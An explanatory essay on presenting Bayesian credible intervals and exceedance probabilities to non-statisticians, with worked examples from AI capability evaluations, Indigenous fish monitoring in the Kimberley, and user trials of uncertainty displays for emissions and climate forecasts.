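# Reporting Bayesian credible intervals for AI evaluations to decision-makers

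## Credible intervals, multilevel models and when an interval should change a decision

A credible interval is a range that contains the true value of a quantity with a stated probability, usually 95%, given the data, the analyst's prior assumptions and the statistical model. Environmental scientists have used credible intervals for some time. Researchers who test AI systems have begun to report them too, because the same AI model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a single attempt at some of the harder tasks costs hundreds of dollars. A score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models) may therefore rest on very few attempts, and would differ somewhat if the testers ran them again.

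People use these scores to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes developers, regulators and independent auditors running tests before release. The results go to a committee inside the company and to regulators and government officials outside it. Many of these readers have no training in statistics.

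A score alone gives a committee little help when it falls near a limit. In *HiBayES*, also from the Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer who has set 25% correct answers on a benchmark as the level for concern. Hardly anyone would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky, but a single number offers no other way to decide. They propose criteria based on probabilities instead. This proposal assumes that the committee can interpret a range of plausible values and will make better decisions after seeing it.

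### Prior, posterior and two kinds of interval

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, the probabilities the analyst assigns to each possible value of a quantity before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each value's prior probability by the probability of the observed data if that value were the true one, then rescales the products so they add up to one. This gives the posterior distribution, the probabilities of each value after seeing the data. To get a 95% credible interval, the analyst usually cuts 2.5% of the posterior probability off each end and reports the range that remains.

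The posterior also gives the exceedance probability, which may suit a committee better than the interval. It is the share of the posterior that lies beyond a threshold someone cares about. Water managers use this measure. *Modelling approaches for monitoring data*, part of Australia's official guidance on water quality, describes how a Bayesian model can give the probability that a pollutant exceeds its guideline value.

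Analysts who prefer to avoid a prior normally report a confidence interval, which, like a credible interval, is written as two numbers and a percentage. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The 95% describes the procedure, and Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory in the 1930s, denied that it was the probability that a particular interval, once computed, contains the true value.

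Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use a lost submersible to show how much confidence intervals and credible intervals can differ. The vessel is 10 metres long with a rescue hatch at its midpoint, and two bubbles rise from random points along its length. The stretch between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position, because the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch half the time. If the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends, so the "50%" interval is certain to contain the hatch. If they surface half a metre apart, the interval contains the hatch only about 5% of the time. If an analyst starts by treating every position as equally likely, their 50% credible interval has a 50% probability of containing the hatch in both cases.

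Confidence and credible intervals differ less in most everyday results. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* (Stephens, 2023) gives the example of a measurement of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and so does the 95% credible interval if the prior is nearly flat across the plausible values. The two intervals differ when the analyst has real prior information, as in the multilevel models below.

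The credible interval has a clear advantage for lay readers because people already read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of more than 15,000 researchers, students and professionals. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, including that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying inside it. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, but later surveys with the same statements found similar misunderstandings. The Australian water guidance itself wrongly defines a 95% confidence interval as one that would contain 95% of the means from repeated experiments. Lytsy and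 colleagues list this belief among common misconceptions and give the real figure as about 83%.

A committee is more likely to read a credible interval correctly without help than a confidence interval. But the 95% probability is only as reliable as the prior and model used to calculate it, and a reader who sees only the two end points cannot check either.

### Partial pooling in a worked example

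Benchmark attempts are grouped within tasks, and tasks within families of similar tasks. A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical model, estimates the groups together. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall mean, most strongly where the group has little data. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Scoring each family separately would leave the small families with very noisy scores, while combining all the data would lose the differences between families.

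Suppose an AI model succeeds on 50% of attempts across a benchmark of hazardous tasks. Its true success rates on different task families vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two in three families lie between 40% and 60%. In one family, the testers made only 10 attempts, and the model succeeded on 8. What is its true success rate in that family?

A single attempt scores either 0 or 100, which gives it a standard deviation of about 50 points when successes and failures are equally common. The average of 10 attempts has a variance of 50²/10 = 250. The variance between families is 10² = 100. The family's own score then gets this weight:

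100 / (100 + 250) ≈ 0.29

The pooled estimate moves 29% of the way from the overall mean to the observed score:

50 + 0.29 × (80 − 50) ≈ 59%

Precisions (the reciprocals of variances) add, so the posterior variance is 1 / (1/100 + 1/250) ≈ 71, and the posterior standard deviation is about 8.5 points. The 95% credible interval is 59 ± 1.96 × 8.5, or roughly 42% to 75%. The family's score alone would have given an estimate of 80%, with a confidence interval from 49% to 111%.

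More attempts weaken the pull. The table keeps the observed score at 80% and varies only the amount of testing. Its last column gives the exceedance probability for a threshold of 65%.

| Attempts in the family | Pooled estimate | 95% credible interval | Probability that the true rate exceeds 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior only) | 50% | 30–70% | 7% |
| 10 | 59% | 42–75% | 22% |
| 40 | 68% | 56–81% | 71% |
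| 100 | 74% | 65–83% | 98% |

Pooling lowers the estimate from 80% to 59% because extreme scores from small samples are usually partly luck, though the drop can look like a trick to someone who has just watched the AI model succeed eight times out of ten. Stephens describes James and Stein's proof that estimates pulled towards a common centre have a smaller expected squared error, taken over all the groups, than the raw averages. This improvement is only on average, and Stephens adds that this kind of pooling works well where the true group values follow a normal distribution and less well where they don't. That condition matters in safety testing because, as Pilditch notes, AI models often excel at one capability while failing at a similar one. If this family really is an exception, pooling has lowered by 21 points the one result that should have worried the committee, and only further attempts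 will correct the estimate.

In practice, multilevel models of success rates use the log-odds scale, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 80% becomes about 1.4. The scale has no limits, so an interval calculated on it can't convert back to an impossible rate such as 111%. Using this scale changes little in this example. The pooled estimate is about 58%, with an interval of roughly 42% to 73%.

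### When the interval should change the decision

Suppose the committee has agreed beforehand that a true success rate above 65% in any family would be dangerous enough to require restricted access. The pooled estimate is 59%, so the committee would release the model if it considered only the point estimate.

It can make two mistakes. It can restrict a model whose true rate is below 65%, at a cost C(needless restriction), or release one whose true rate is above 65%, at a cost C(missed danger). Write p for the exceedance probability and take both costs as fixed. Restricting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(needless restriction), and releasing has an expected cost of p × C(missed danger). Restricting is the cheaper option when

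p > C(needless restriction) / [C(needless restriction) + C(missed danger)]

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In the example p is about 22%, so the committee should restrict the model even though the point estimate lies below the threshold. If a needless restriction counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.78 from restricting the model and about 2 from releasing it.

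The width of the interval alone can change the decision. If more data narrowed the interval to 51–66% while the estimate stayed at 59%, the exceedance probability would fall to about 5%, and the same committee, weighing the two errors as before, should now release. The top of that interval is still above 65%, so the rule "restrict if the interval crosses the line" would give the wrong answer. A committee that restricts whenever the top of a 95% interval passes the threshold is acting on a 2.5% chance of danger. It is treating a miss as 39 times as bad as a needless restriction, which it may believe but should at least know it has assumed.

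If a miss and a needless restriction are equally bad, the cut-off for restricting is an exceedance probability of 50%. When the posterior is roughly symmetric, the probability passes 50% only if the point estimate passes the threshold, so the interval adds nothing to the choice. In the example, the point estimate is below the threshold and the committee releases. It would restrict instead once a miss is about three and a half times as bad as a needless restriction.

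Weather forecasters have long used the same rule, which they call the cost-loss model. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe someone who can pay C for protection against a loss L, and who should pay when the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. If C is a tenth of L, the cut-off is 10%. This matches the committee's case, because needless protection wastes C, while going unprotected in bad weather costs L − C, or 9C, more than protection would have. They also calculated what forecasts of rain over Europe in the summer of 2014 would have been worth to users who followed such rules. A single best forecast was worth no more than long-run averages to users whose ratio of cost to loss was very high or very low. Probability forecasts had value for a much wider range of users.

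Some medical statisticians hold that intervals should play no part in the choice. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a traveller choosing between a bus that connects with the train 70% of the time and one that does so 67% of the time. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the traveller has to take one of them and should take the first. They also imagine a cancer-risk model that would spare 9 men in every 100 an unnecessary biopsy. In a study of 600 patients, the best estimate would support using the model. If doctors insisted on a 95% interval that excluded harm, the study would need about 20,000 patients, and the unnecessary biopsies would continue in the meantime.

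This is mostly consistent with the advice of Vickers and colleagues to take the option with the lower expected loss, however small the gap. In the bus example, the probabilities of catching the train already are the expected payoffs, so uncertainty about them doesn't affect the choice. The release committee starts with a success rate instead, and the harm jumps when that rate crosses a threshold, so it needs the spread of the posterior to calculate the expected losses. Once it has calculated them, it can follow the advice in full. Conventions like the one *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends, which would declare one AI model better than another only when their credible intervals do not overlap, suit a published ranking. They are a bad guide to a release decision, because holding a model back also has an expected loss.

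The hard part is specifying the losses. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) applies the general form of the rule, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, to severe-weather warnings in Britain. Forecasters and householders face different losses, so the same forecast can justify a red warning for one and an amber warning for the other. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, was using a tool that gave fewer high-level warnings than the paper's rule would have given for a typical member of the public. Likewise, a company and a regulator could share one posterior and both reason correctly, yet disagree about the release. Economou and colleagues think an agency's position is hard to defend if it cannot put numbers on its losses and open them to outside scrutiny. Treating losses as fixed is also a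 simplification. If the harm grows with every point above 65%, the exceedance probability alone is not enough, and the committee has to average the loss over the whole posterior.

The rule also fails if the posterior is too narrow. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening, where a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, so patients should be treated if their risk is above one third. A patient with a true risk of 40% should therefore be treated, but an overconfident model that puts the risk at 23% would leave the patient untreated. In *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, Bench (2026) met the same problem in an AI system that detects irregular heartbeats from wearable sensors. Bench converted the system's probabilities into expected costs and discarded the predictions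 with the highest expected costs. This generally saved money when the two kinds of error had very unequal costs, but the benefit varied once Bench added noise to the signals and the probabilities became less reliable.

An interval that doesn't change the decision may still be a reason to run more tests. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of new data as the expected loss now minus the expected loss after collecting the data. In the case where both errors carry equal losses, the committee releases the model with a 22% chance of being wrong. A perfect test would remove that risk, so any real test is worth at most 22% of the loss from a missed danger.

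Pilditch's software uses a simpler rule and stops testing once the credible interval is narrower than a width the user chooses. With the width set at 5 points, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned attempts across nine trial settings and changed the scores very little. It requires far more precision for success rates below 1%, where a single rare success can matter a great deal. Width is only a rough guide to the value of more data. An interval of 10% to 40% is wide, but more testing is unnecessary if the danger threshold is 65%. A committee that leaves a model on the market while it waits for a narrower interval is deciding to keep it there for now. Vickers and colleagues warn that in public health, calls for more research delayed curbs on tobacco and pollution for years.

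### Three questions about an interval

All of this describes what an ideal reader would do with an interval. For real committees, there are three separate questions: whether they understand the interval, whether it changes their choice, and whether the new choice is better than the one they would have made from the score alone.

Evidence on one of these is weak evidence on the others. The surveys that Lytsy and colleagues collected are mostly about understanding. Palmer and Richardson's calculation is about the quality of decisions made by a hypothetical user who never misapplies the rule. Bench measured the costs of decisions and states explicitly that the work does not show any improvement in clinicians' understanding. The answers can also conflict. Officials who could not define a posterior distribution might still decide well if someone gave them an exceedance probability and a cut-off.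 A committee with equal costs might read "42% to 75%" correctly, be alarmed by the 75%, and restrict a model that it should have released.

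## Fish monitoring with the Bardi Jawi Rangers in Australia

The Bardi Jawi people live on the Dampier Peninsula, in the remote Kimberley region of northwestern Australia, and rely on fish for food and livelihood. Their rangers look after an Indigenous Protected Area, which Traditional Owners manage for conservation under an agreement with the government. In 2018 the rangers invited the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS), a national research agency, to help design a fish monitoring programme. AIMS scientists analyse the fish counts with a multilevel Bayesian model and take the results back to the rangers, Elders and managers. Like a release committee, these readers have to choose among a few possible actions based on a noisy measurement.

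*Incorporating uncertainty in Indigenous sea Country monitoring with Bayesian statistics* (Cure, Barneche and colleagues, 2024) describes the first five years of fish monitoring with the Bardi Jawi Rangers, from the underwater videos to a coloured pie chart for non-statisticians. "Sea Country" is the Indigenous term for traditional coastal and sea estates, including their cultural and spiritual values.

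### Counting fish on video

Tides in the area reach 12 metres, currents run at up to 10 knots, and sharks and crocodiles are common, so the programme doesn't use divers. The rangers lower a steel frame onto the reef, with cameras and a bag of crushed pilchards in front of them, and film for 30 minutes. They did this every August or September from 2018 to 2022, at five spots on each of four reefs, and added a fifth reef in 2020 and 2022. Two of the 110 videos had an obstructed view, which left 108 observations.

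An analyst watching a video can't tell whether a fish coming into view has already been counted, so for each species the analyst records the largest number visible in any single frame. The index of abundance is the sum of these numbers over ten species or groups, such as coral trout and mangrove jack, that the rangers and Elders chose because they are important as food.

The counts differ a great deal from one video to the next. Cure and colleagues used a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts that scatter more widely than a simple random process would produce. The expected count, μ, depends on where and when the rangers filmed:

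ln(μ) = overall mean + station + site + year + site-by-year

A station is one filming spot and a site is one reef. The site-by-year term lets one reef have a bad year while the others have a normal one. The model partially pools years as well as reefs.

The overall mean was 13.5 fish per video, with a 95% credible interval (the narrowest range that holds 95% of the posterior) from 3.0 to 23.6. Individual videos vary even more. The model uses a negative binomial distribution, which has a variance of μ + μ²/φ, and the estimate of φ was about 1.8. At the average count, this gives a standard deviation of about 11 fish, whereas a Poisson model would give less than 4.

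The model explained 36% of the variation in the counts. Cure and colleagues also tried adding time of day, depth, tide, current and water clarity, but none of the combinations they tried improved the model's predictions, as the article's supplement shows.

### From a posterior to a traffic light

The rangers' management plan rates the health of the fish in four colours. Dark green ("very good") means the fish need little intervention. Light green ("good") means their health is within the acceptable range but needs some intervention to stay there. Yellow ("fair") means it is outside that range and needs human intervention, and red ("poor") means recovery would be very difficult. People used to assign these ratings by judgement. For the video surveys, the partnership set numerical limits, using abundance in 2018 as the baseline. At least 90% of the baseline counts as very good, and 68% counts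 as fair.

The model's output is a set of 10,000 draws from the posterior, each a complete set of plausible values for everything in the equation. For each draw, the analyst divides abundance in a later year by abundance in 2018:

exp(overall mean + year 2019) / exp(overall mean + year 2018) = exp(year 2019 − year 2018)

The overall mean cancels in the ratio, so the wide interval around 13.5 fish doesn't carry over directly to the comparison between years. If 4,000 of the 10,000 ratios are above 0.9, the probability of "very good" is 40%. Cure and colleagues call this the credibility of the category. It is the exceedance probability from the previous section, calculated for several thresholds. Cure and colleagues showed the rangers the four probabilities as slices of a pie chart, in the plan's colours.

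The probability that fish had declined since 2018 was 75% in 2019, 65% in 2020, 32% in 2021 and 65% in 2022. Even so, the status was "very good" in all four years because that was the most probable category each time, with a probability that ranged from 40.4% to 82%.

The partnership's category limits help to explain this. "Very good" covers any change from a 10% fall upwards, while "good" and "fair" have limits on both sides. A wide posterior extends past both limits of a bounded category, so the open-ended category tends to contain the largest share. In the year with the 40.4% figure, almost certainly 2019, about 60% of the posterior, including its median, lay below the limit for "very good". The fish were probably in a state for which the plan prescribes at least some intervention, but the reported status was the one that needs little.

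In the raw data for 2019, the median count was 68% of the 2018 median, which is "fair", so switching to probabilities raised the status by two grades. Part of the rise came from partial pooling, which pulled the estimate for a low year back towards the average. The rest came from the rule of picking the grade with the largest share of the probability.

The higher rating could still be the more accurate one, because a median of 20 such variable videos is unreliable, as an earlier version of the work shows. *Communicating uncertainty in Indigenous sea Country monitoring with Bayesian statistics* (Cure, Barneche and colleagues, 2023) had only three years of data and compared means instead of medians, which put 2020 at 60% of the baseline, or "fair". In the later article, the medians put 2020 at 106%, or "very good". The model's probability of a decline in 2020 hardly changed, from 67% to 65%,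 which is a good argument for giving managers the posterior.

Cure and colleagues expect managers to keep reporting the largest slice and to treat the other slices as a guide to the risk of that choice. But by the loss rule in the previous section, picking the most probable category is right only if all wrong ratings are equally bad. For people who eat the fish, missing a real decline is presumably worse than intervening unnecessarily. If it is four times as bad, managers should intervene once the yellow and red slices together exceed 20%, even if dark green is the largest slice.

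Fisheries managers in Alaska have a threshold that suits this approach. *Bayesian stock assessment of Pacific herring in Prince William Sound, Alaska* compares the state's forecast for 2013 with a Bayesian estimate. The state forecast 23,673 tonnes of herring, above the lower regulatory threshold of 19,958 tonnes. The Bayesian median was 19,410 tonnes, so the stock was slightly more likely than not to be below the threshold. The 95% credible interval, 12,150 to 31,740 tonnes, contained both the state's forecast and the threshold, so a manager who saw only the interval would have learned little about which side of the threshold the stock was on.

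A single rating for the whole area also hides differences between reefs. The management plan reports on Bardi Jawi sea Country as a unit, but the multilevel model also gives a posterior for each reef, and Cure and colleagues show the reefs' pie charts on a map. The partnership had chosen reefs in different clan areas so that each group could learn about its own waters. Djulbard and Jigoorloon were mostly "poor" or "fair", while Ngamagoon and Joorrol had a high probability of being "very good". An overall "very good" would mislead anyone who fishes at Djulbard. Nobody yet knows what causes the differences between reefs. Jigoorloon and Joorrol are both close to a boat launch despite their different ratings, and there are no records of how much fishing takes place.

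### What the surveys could detect

Probabilities like these help managers only if they change when the number of fish changes. Cure and colleagues checked this with simulated data. They took 500 draws from the posterior, used each to generate five ordinary years of counts, and then added a sixth year in which between 0% and 95% of the fish had disappeared. They fitted the model to each simulated dataset and recorded the estimated probability of a decline. With six sizes of loss and three amounts of filming, this took 9,000 runs.

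The average probability of a decline passed 80% only once 50% to 70% of the fish had gone. The probability was about 60% after a 30% loss and about 40% with no loss. Losses of 10% to 50% did not produce high probabilities for "good" or "fair", as they should have. Filming at 20 spots on each reef instead of 5 brought no improvement.

Cure and colleagues point out that the average should have been 50% with no loss. It was probably lower because the test compared the sixth year with all five earlier years, while the simulated losses started from the level of 2018, which was probably a better year than most. A sixth year that matched 2018 would then look like a small increase. If this is the reason, the surveys are somewhat better at detecting a fall from the five-year average than the simulation suggests.

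The failure of extra filming is more instructive. Cure and colleagues suggest that the index mixes species with very different habits, and that fish numbers vary sharply over a few hundred metres. The model's estimates point to another cause. On the log scale, the standard deviation between years is 0.38 and the site-by-year standard deviation is 0.48. The scatter of a single video is about 0.79, from the negative binomial formula above. With 5 videos on each of four reefs, and leaving out the small differences between stations, the noise in one year's result has a standard deviation of

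√(0.38² + 0.48²/4 + 0.79²/20) ≈ 0.48

With 20 videos on each reef it is

√(0.38² + 0.48²/4 + 0.79²/80) ≈ 0.46

A 30% loss of fish is a change of 0.36 on this scale, which is smaller than either figure. Extra videos reduce only the last term. Most of the noise comes from differences between years, and a survey covers only one year no matter how many cameras the rangers use. Testers who repeatedly run an AI model on the same few tasks face a similar limit, because the extra attempts give no information about other tasks.

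Two more years of surveys seem to have helped where more cameras did not. The table compares the two versions of the analysis.

| | 2023 version | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 3 | 5 |
| Videos | 64 | 108 |
| Mean count and 95% credible interval | 10.6 (0.8–20.9) | 13.5 (3.0–23.6) |
| Average probability of a decline after a simulated 30% loss | 50% | about 60% |
| Loss needed before that probability passes 80% | 95% | 50–70% |

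Five years is a short time for estimating how much one year normally differs from another, and the 95% credible interval for the standard deviation between years runs from 0.01 to 0.94. According to the supplement, the priors influenced some of the model's standard deviations, probably because the programme is young. The probabilities in the pie chart depend partly on these standard deviations. The model also treats every difference between 2018 and 2022 as natural variation, so a slow decline that began in those years would be included in the normal range.

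### What the display changed

The analysis changed the scientists' views. Cure and colleagues now question the limits of the categories, since the Bardi Jawi people want abundant fish and the top rating still allows a 10% fall. They suggest the ratings might also have to recognise increases above the baseline. They are considering replacing the 2018 baseline with a moving average, analysing different kinds of fish separately, and surveying a larger area. Anyone reading the plan could have noticed the 10% allowance, but the weakness of the surveys was much harder to see. The scientists found this weakness because they had worked out what the uncertainty meant for each category.

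There is much less evidence about the rangers. According to Cure and colleagues, rangers and community members are "most comfortable with results presented as annual means" joined by trend lines. In meetings they discuss the mean and whether it has risen or fallen, although the scientists add that they are "now embracing uncertainty" in the discussion. They also want a single colour that they can easily share with the community.

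The scientists' description of the display has changed. The 2023 version reports that the rangers generally found posterior curves, shaded in the traffic-light colours, intuitive. The 2024 article describes pie charts and calls the probabilities "more informative"; the earlier version called them "more intuitive". In AIMS's *Unravelling monitoring trends for sea Country management* (2024), a news story about the article, Cure again calls them "intuitive". None of these accounts describes asking rangers to read a chart and checking their answers.

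The judgements about understanding come from notes the scientists kept on people's engagement and feedback. Cure and colleagues acknowledge that the notes reflect "the perceptions of western scientists" and describe a formal test of understanding as the next step. Six rangers co-authored the 2023 version, so the rangers had a say in how the work was presented, but co-authors are a poor sample of the wider audience.

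The feedback summary in the supplement comes from a week-long workshop in 2020–21 at the school in One Arm Point, a Bardi Jawi community. The Western Australian Marine Science Institution (WAMSI) describes it in *Scientists Examine Ways to Return Knowledge to Country*. The scientists tried six formats with pupils, rangers and Elders, including report cards, videos, posters and an art workshop. Large printed maps with graphs worked well in small groups. Online maps were more attractive than slides but needed an internet connection, which is often slow in remote communities. The scientists also found that rangers could handle more complex material than Elders or children could. These lessons about formats would help anyone presenting results to a mixed audience, but they do not show whether people understood a probability.

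The community has welcomed the programme. Kevin George, an Elder and senior cultural ranger, told AIMS that the Bardi Jawi people "feel engaged, informed and empowered". This is good evidence that they value the partnership, but people can feel informed by a pie chart and still misread it. The rangers kept the message simple when they presented results themselves. In a conference abstract whose first author is a ranger, *Evolution of a Sustainable Sea Country Monitoring Program That Delivers Results*, Howard, Cure and colleagues (2022) report that the trends suggest sea Country "remains healthy despite some bleaching events". They give no probability for this, although an abstract leaves little room for one.

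Cure and colleagues state that the work has not yet led to any decision on the status of the fish or on catch quotas. The Bardi Jawi people continue to manage their fishing by traditional methods, mostly by limiting the catch to seasons when the fish are fat. The rangers and other Traditional Owners used monitoring results in negotiations over the zones of a new marine park, but Cure and colleagues do not report that the probabilities changed any zone. To learn whether the pie chart affects choices, someone would have to show it to some managers and a trend line to others, then compare their decisions. Researchers have run similar comparisons with displays of emissions and species trends.

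The programme has continued without such a test. *Co-producing marine knowledge* (Cure, Depczynski and colleagues, 2025) lists the Bayesian approach to communicating uncertainty among the programme's outcomes after eight years, along with a school programme and contributions to local marine parks. The researchers plan to help the rangers interpret and communicate the trends themselves. In AIMS's *Science and traditional knowledge combine for sea Country* (2025), Cure reports that the rangers had just recorded an extensive coral bleaching event. If the bleaching reduces fish numbers, later surveys could show whether the probabilities change after a real disturbance and whether managers act on them.

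## Trials of displays for emissions, species trends and climate forecasts

Nobody has tested how well the Bardi Jawi Rangers read their pie charts, but researchers have tested displays on people who use other environmental estimates in their jobs. Milne, Glendining and colleagues asked users of the UK's emissions figures to judge six displays of the same results (*Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, 2015). Bosetti, Weber and colleagues measured how far a forecast changed the beliefs of policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference (*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*). Ecologists and water scientists have also proposed replacements for the usual error band, but with much less evidence from users.

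### Six displays of farm emissions

Industrialised countries have to report their greenhouse gas emissions to the United Nations every year, along with the uncertainty as far as they can calculate it. For farming, analysts multiply a quantity, such as the number of cattle, by an emission factor, such as the amount of gas one animal produces. They don't know either number exactly, so they draw plausible values of both at random, calculate the emissions, and repeat this many times. Readers can use the resulting distribution much like a posterior distribution. The manual of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, calls the middle 95% of the results a "confidence interval", but the 95% is a probability for the emissions themselves, as in a credible interval.

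Take the trend in methane from Welsh farms between 1990 and 2010. The average of the simulations was −0.13, which means a fall, and the 95% interval ran from −0.34 to 0.08. If the distribution is roughly normal, about 89% of the simulations showed a fall. Milne and colleagues presented results like this in six ways:

- a calibrated phrase, to which the IPCC has attached a range of probabilities (here "likely", which covers 66% to 100%)
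- a probability (89%)
- a confidence interval (−0.34 to 0.08)
- a histogram, with bars whose heights give the number of simulations in each range of values
- a box plot, with a box around the middle half of the simulations, a line at the median, and "whiskers" that reach to the ends of the 95% interval
- a shaded array, which is a single bar that is darkest at the most probable values

All 64 participants used the emissions figures professionally, and almost two thirds worked in research. Government and environmental organisations supplied at most six people each, and the rest came from industry bodies such as the National Farmers' Union. About a third had studied mathematics only to the age of 16, a third to 18 and a third at university.

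At three workshops, participants spent up to 90 minutes walking round six posters, one for each display, in random order. Stewards could explain the questionnaire but not the displays. Every poster covered the same four tasks: comparing nitrous oxide emissions from the four countries of the UK, comparing methane emissions with a reference level, deciding whether methane had fallen since 1990, and deciding whether a change in grassland management would cut nitrous oxide.

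For each task, participants marked whether the display gave too little information, the information they wanted, or too much, and rated how easy it was to interpret. Two further questions asked whether it was clear from the poster that emissions were most uncertain for England, and whether it was clear that a fall in emissions was less certain for Scotland than for England. At the end, participants voted for the best display. The second column of the table pools the answers from all four tasks.

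| Display | "Shows the information I want" | Votes for best display | Whether the two conclusions were clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated phrases | 27% | 10% | Not asked |
| Probabilities | 51% | 6% | Second conclusion clear to over 70% |
| Confidence intervals | 64% | 11% | Worst display for the first conclusion |
| Histograms | 59% | 9% | Less successful for the second conclusion |
| Shaded arrays | 56% | 17% | Best display for the first conclusion |
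| Box plots | 72% | 47% | Second conclusion clear to over 70% |

Box plots won the poll easily, but mainly because so many of the voters were researchers. Most researchers found them clear, while the other professions had no consistent view. People who had left mathematics at 16 were mostly split between finding the plot clear and having understood it after a while. The same poll in a government department could well have had a different winner.

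Most participants wanted more information than the phrases gave. For the comparison of the four countries, the poster could only describe every estimate as "very uncertain", and 51 of 63 participants thought this was too little. With confidence intervals, 17 people wanted more information when comparing emissions with the reference level, against 7 or 8 for each of the other tasks. That comparison called for the probability of being over a limit, which an interval does not give. But participants also disagreed about the display that did give it. Of the 62 who rated the probability for this task, 25 found the amount of information right, 18 wanted more and 19 wanted less.

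These are all opinions about displays. Milne and colleagues did not want people to feel that they were taking a test, so they never asked anyone to work out a result from a poster. The two questions about conclusions come closest, but they are weak evidence of understanding because both conclusions were true, and somebody who ticked "yes" every time would have got both right.

The first conclusion was also ambiguous. England's emissions had the widest interval in tonnes because England emits the most, but as a percentage of the estimate, the intervals for all four countries were about the same, from roughly 60% below to 100% above. The confidence interval poster may have done so badly because it gave both tonnes and percentages, whereas a shaded array shows only the width in tonnes.

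Participants also wrote down the range of probabilities they associated with each IPCC phrase, which is a better measure of understanding. Most were broadly right, but they took "about as likely as not", which the IPCC defines as 33% to 66%, to mean a probability of at least 50%. Experts also disagree about such words. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), members of a scientific advisory board at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave minimum probabilities for a "likely" carcinogen that differed by a factor of about 10,000.

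Some participants also misread the histograms, thinking that a taller histogram meant higher emissions when it meant that the simulations varied less. Someone who makes this mistake could easily rank two sources of emissions in the wrong order. The histogram still scored better than the shaded array on the amount of information, so a display can satisfy people who have misunderstood it.

Most participants (72%) wanted a combination of displays for their own profession. The government group favoured combining phrases, box plots and shaded arrays. Milne and colleagues recommend a similar combination for non-researchers, with the intuitive display first and the numbers after it. That seems sensible, but it is based on the preferences of a few officials. The trial did not test the combinations or require anyone to make a decision.

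### Policymakers at the Paris climate conference

Bosetti and colleagues individually interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries during the Paris conference. More than half were negotiators, including eight who led their country's delegation. Few experiments on uncertainty have had participants with so much influence over the decision in question.

The interviewers first asked how much the world would warm by 2100 if countries carried out the pledges made for Paris. Each policymaker gave a probability for each of four ranges: below 2 °C, 2–3 °C, 3–4 °C and above 4 °C. They thought 2–3 °C was the most likely and 3–4 °C almost as likely. The median probability for less than 2 °C was only 8%, although the agreement they were negotiating aims for well below 2 °C. Representatives of emerging economies and of countries vulnerable to climate change put more probability on warming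 above 4 °C than the others did.

Only 18% of respondents gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, and Bosetti and colleagues rescaled the rest. Other studies found the same mistake among doctors, lawyers and option traders, so it is not unique to policymakers. A committee may therefore struggle to produce coherent probabilities itself, even if it can use those an analyst provides.

The interviewers then described a future in which emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030, and showed what 30 climate models projected for it. Each policymaker saw one of three charts, chosen at random. The first was a box covering the central 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean. The second added a dot for each model outside the box. The third had a dot for every model. The policymakers then gave their four probabilities again, "based on the projections we have just shown you".

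About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly, and another 61% moved towards them. About 18% repeated all four of their original answers. Overall, the new answers were closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecast. For example, someone who starts at 40%, sees a forecast of 60% and settles on 45% has given the forecast a weight of a quarter.

The chart with a dot for every model had the most influence. Policymakers who saw it were more likely to move closer to the forecast, for every range except warming above 4 °C. They rated all three charts about 4.6 out of 7 for credibility, and the evidence that they found the dot chart more informative than the plain box was slight (p = 0.08). If Bosetti and colleagues had asked only for opinions, as Milne and colleagues did, they would have found little difference between the charts.

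They repeated the main parts of the experiment in May 2016 with business students from seven European schools, who were in Rotterdam to play national delegations in a mock negotiation. The article gives the number of students as 140 in one place and 113 in another. The students had prepared for months and started with much the same beliefs as the policymakers, but they moved further towards the forecast, and 25% reported it almost exactly. The choice of chart made no significant difference to them. A trial on students alone would therefore have overestimated how readily policymakers accept a forecast, and would not have detected the one change in format that helped them.

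The reason the policymakers held on to their views is less clear. Their median confidence in their first answers was 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4 for the students. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident ones stayed further from the forecast. Negotiators stayed further away still, but their confidence made no difference. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may avoid giving answers that conflict with their country's position. Executives who have already promised a launch date might treat a test result in the same way, though the experiment can't show that.

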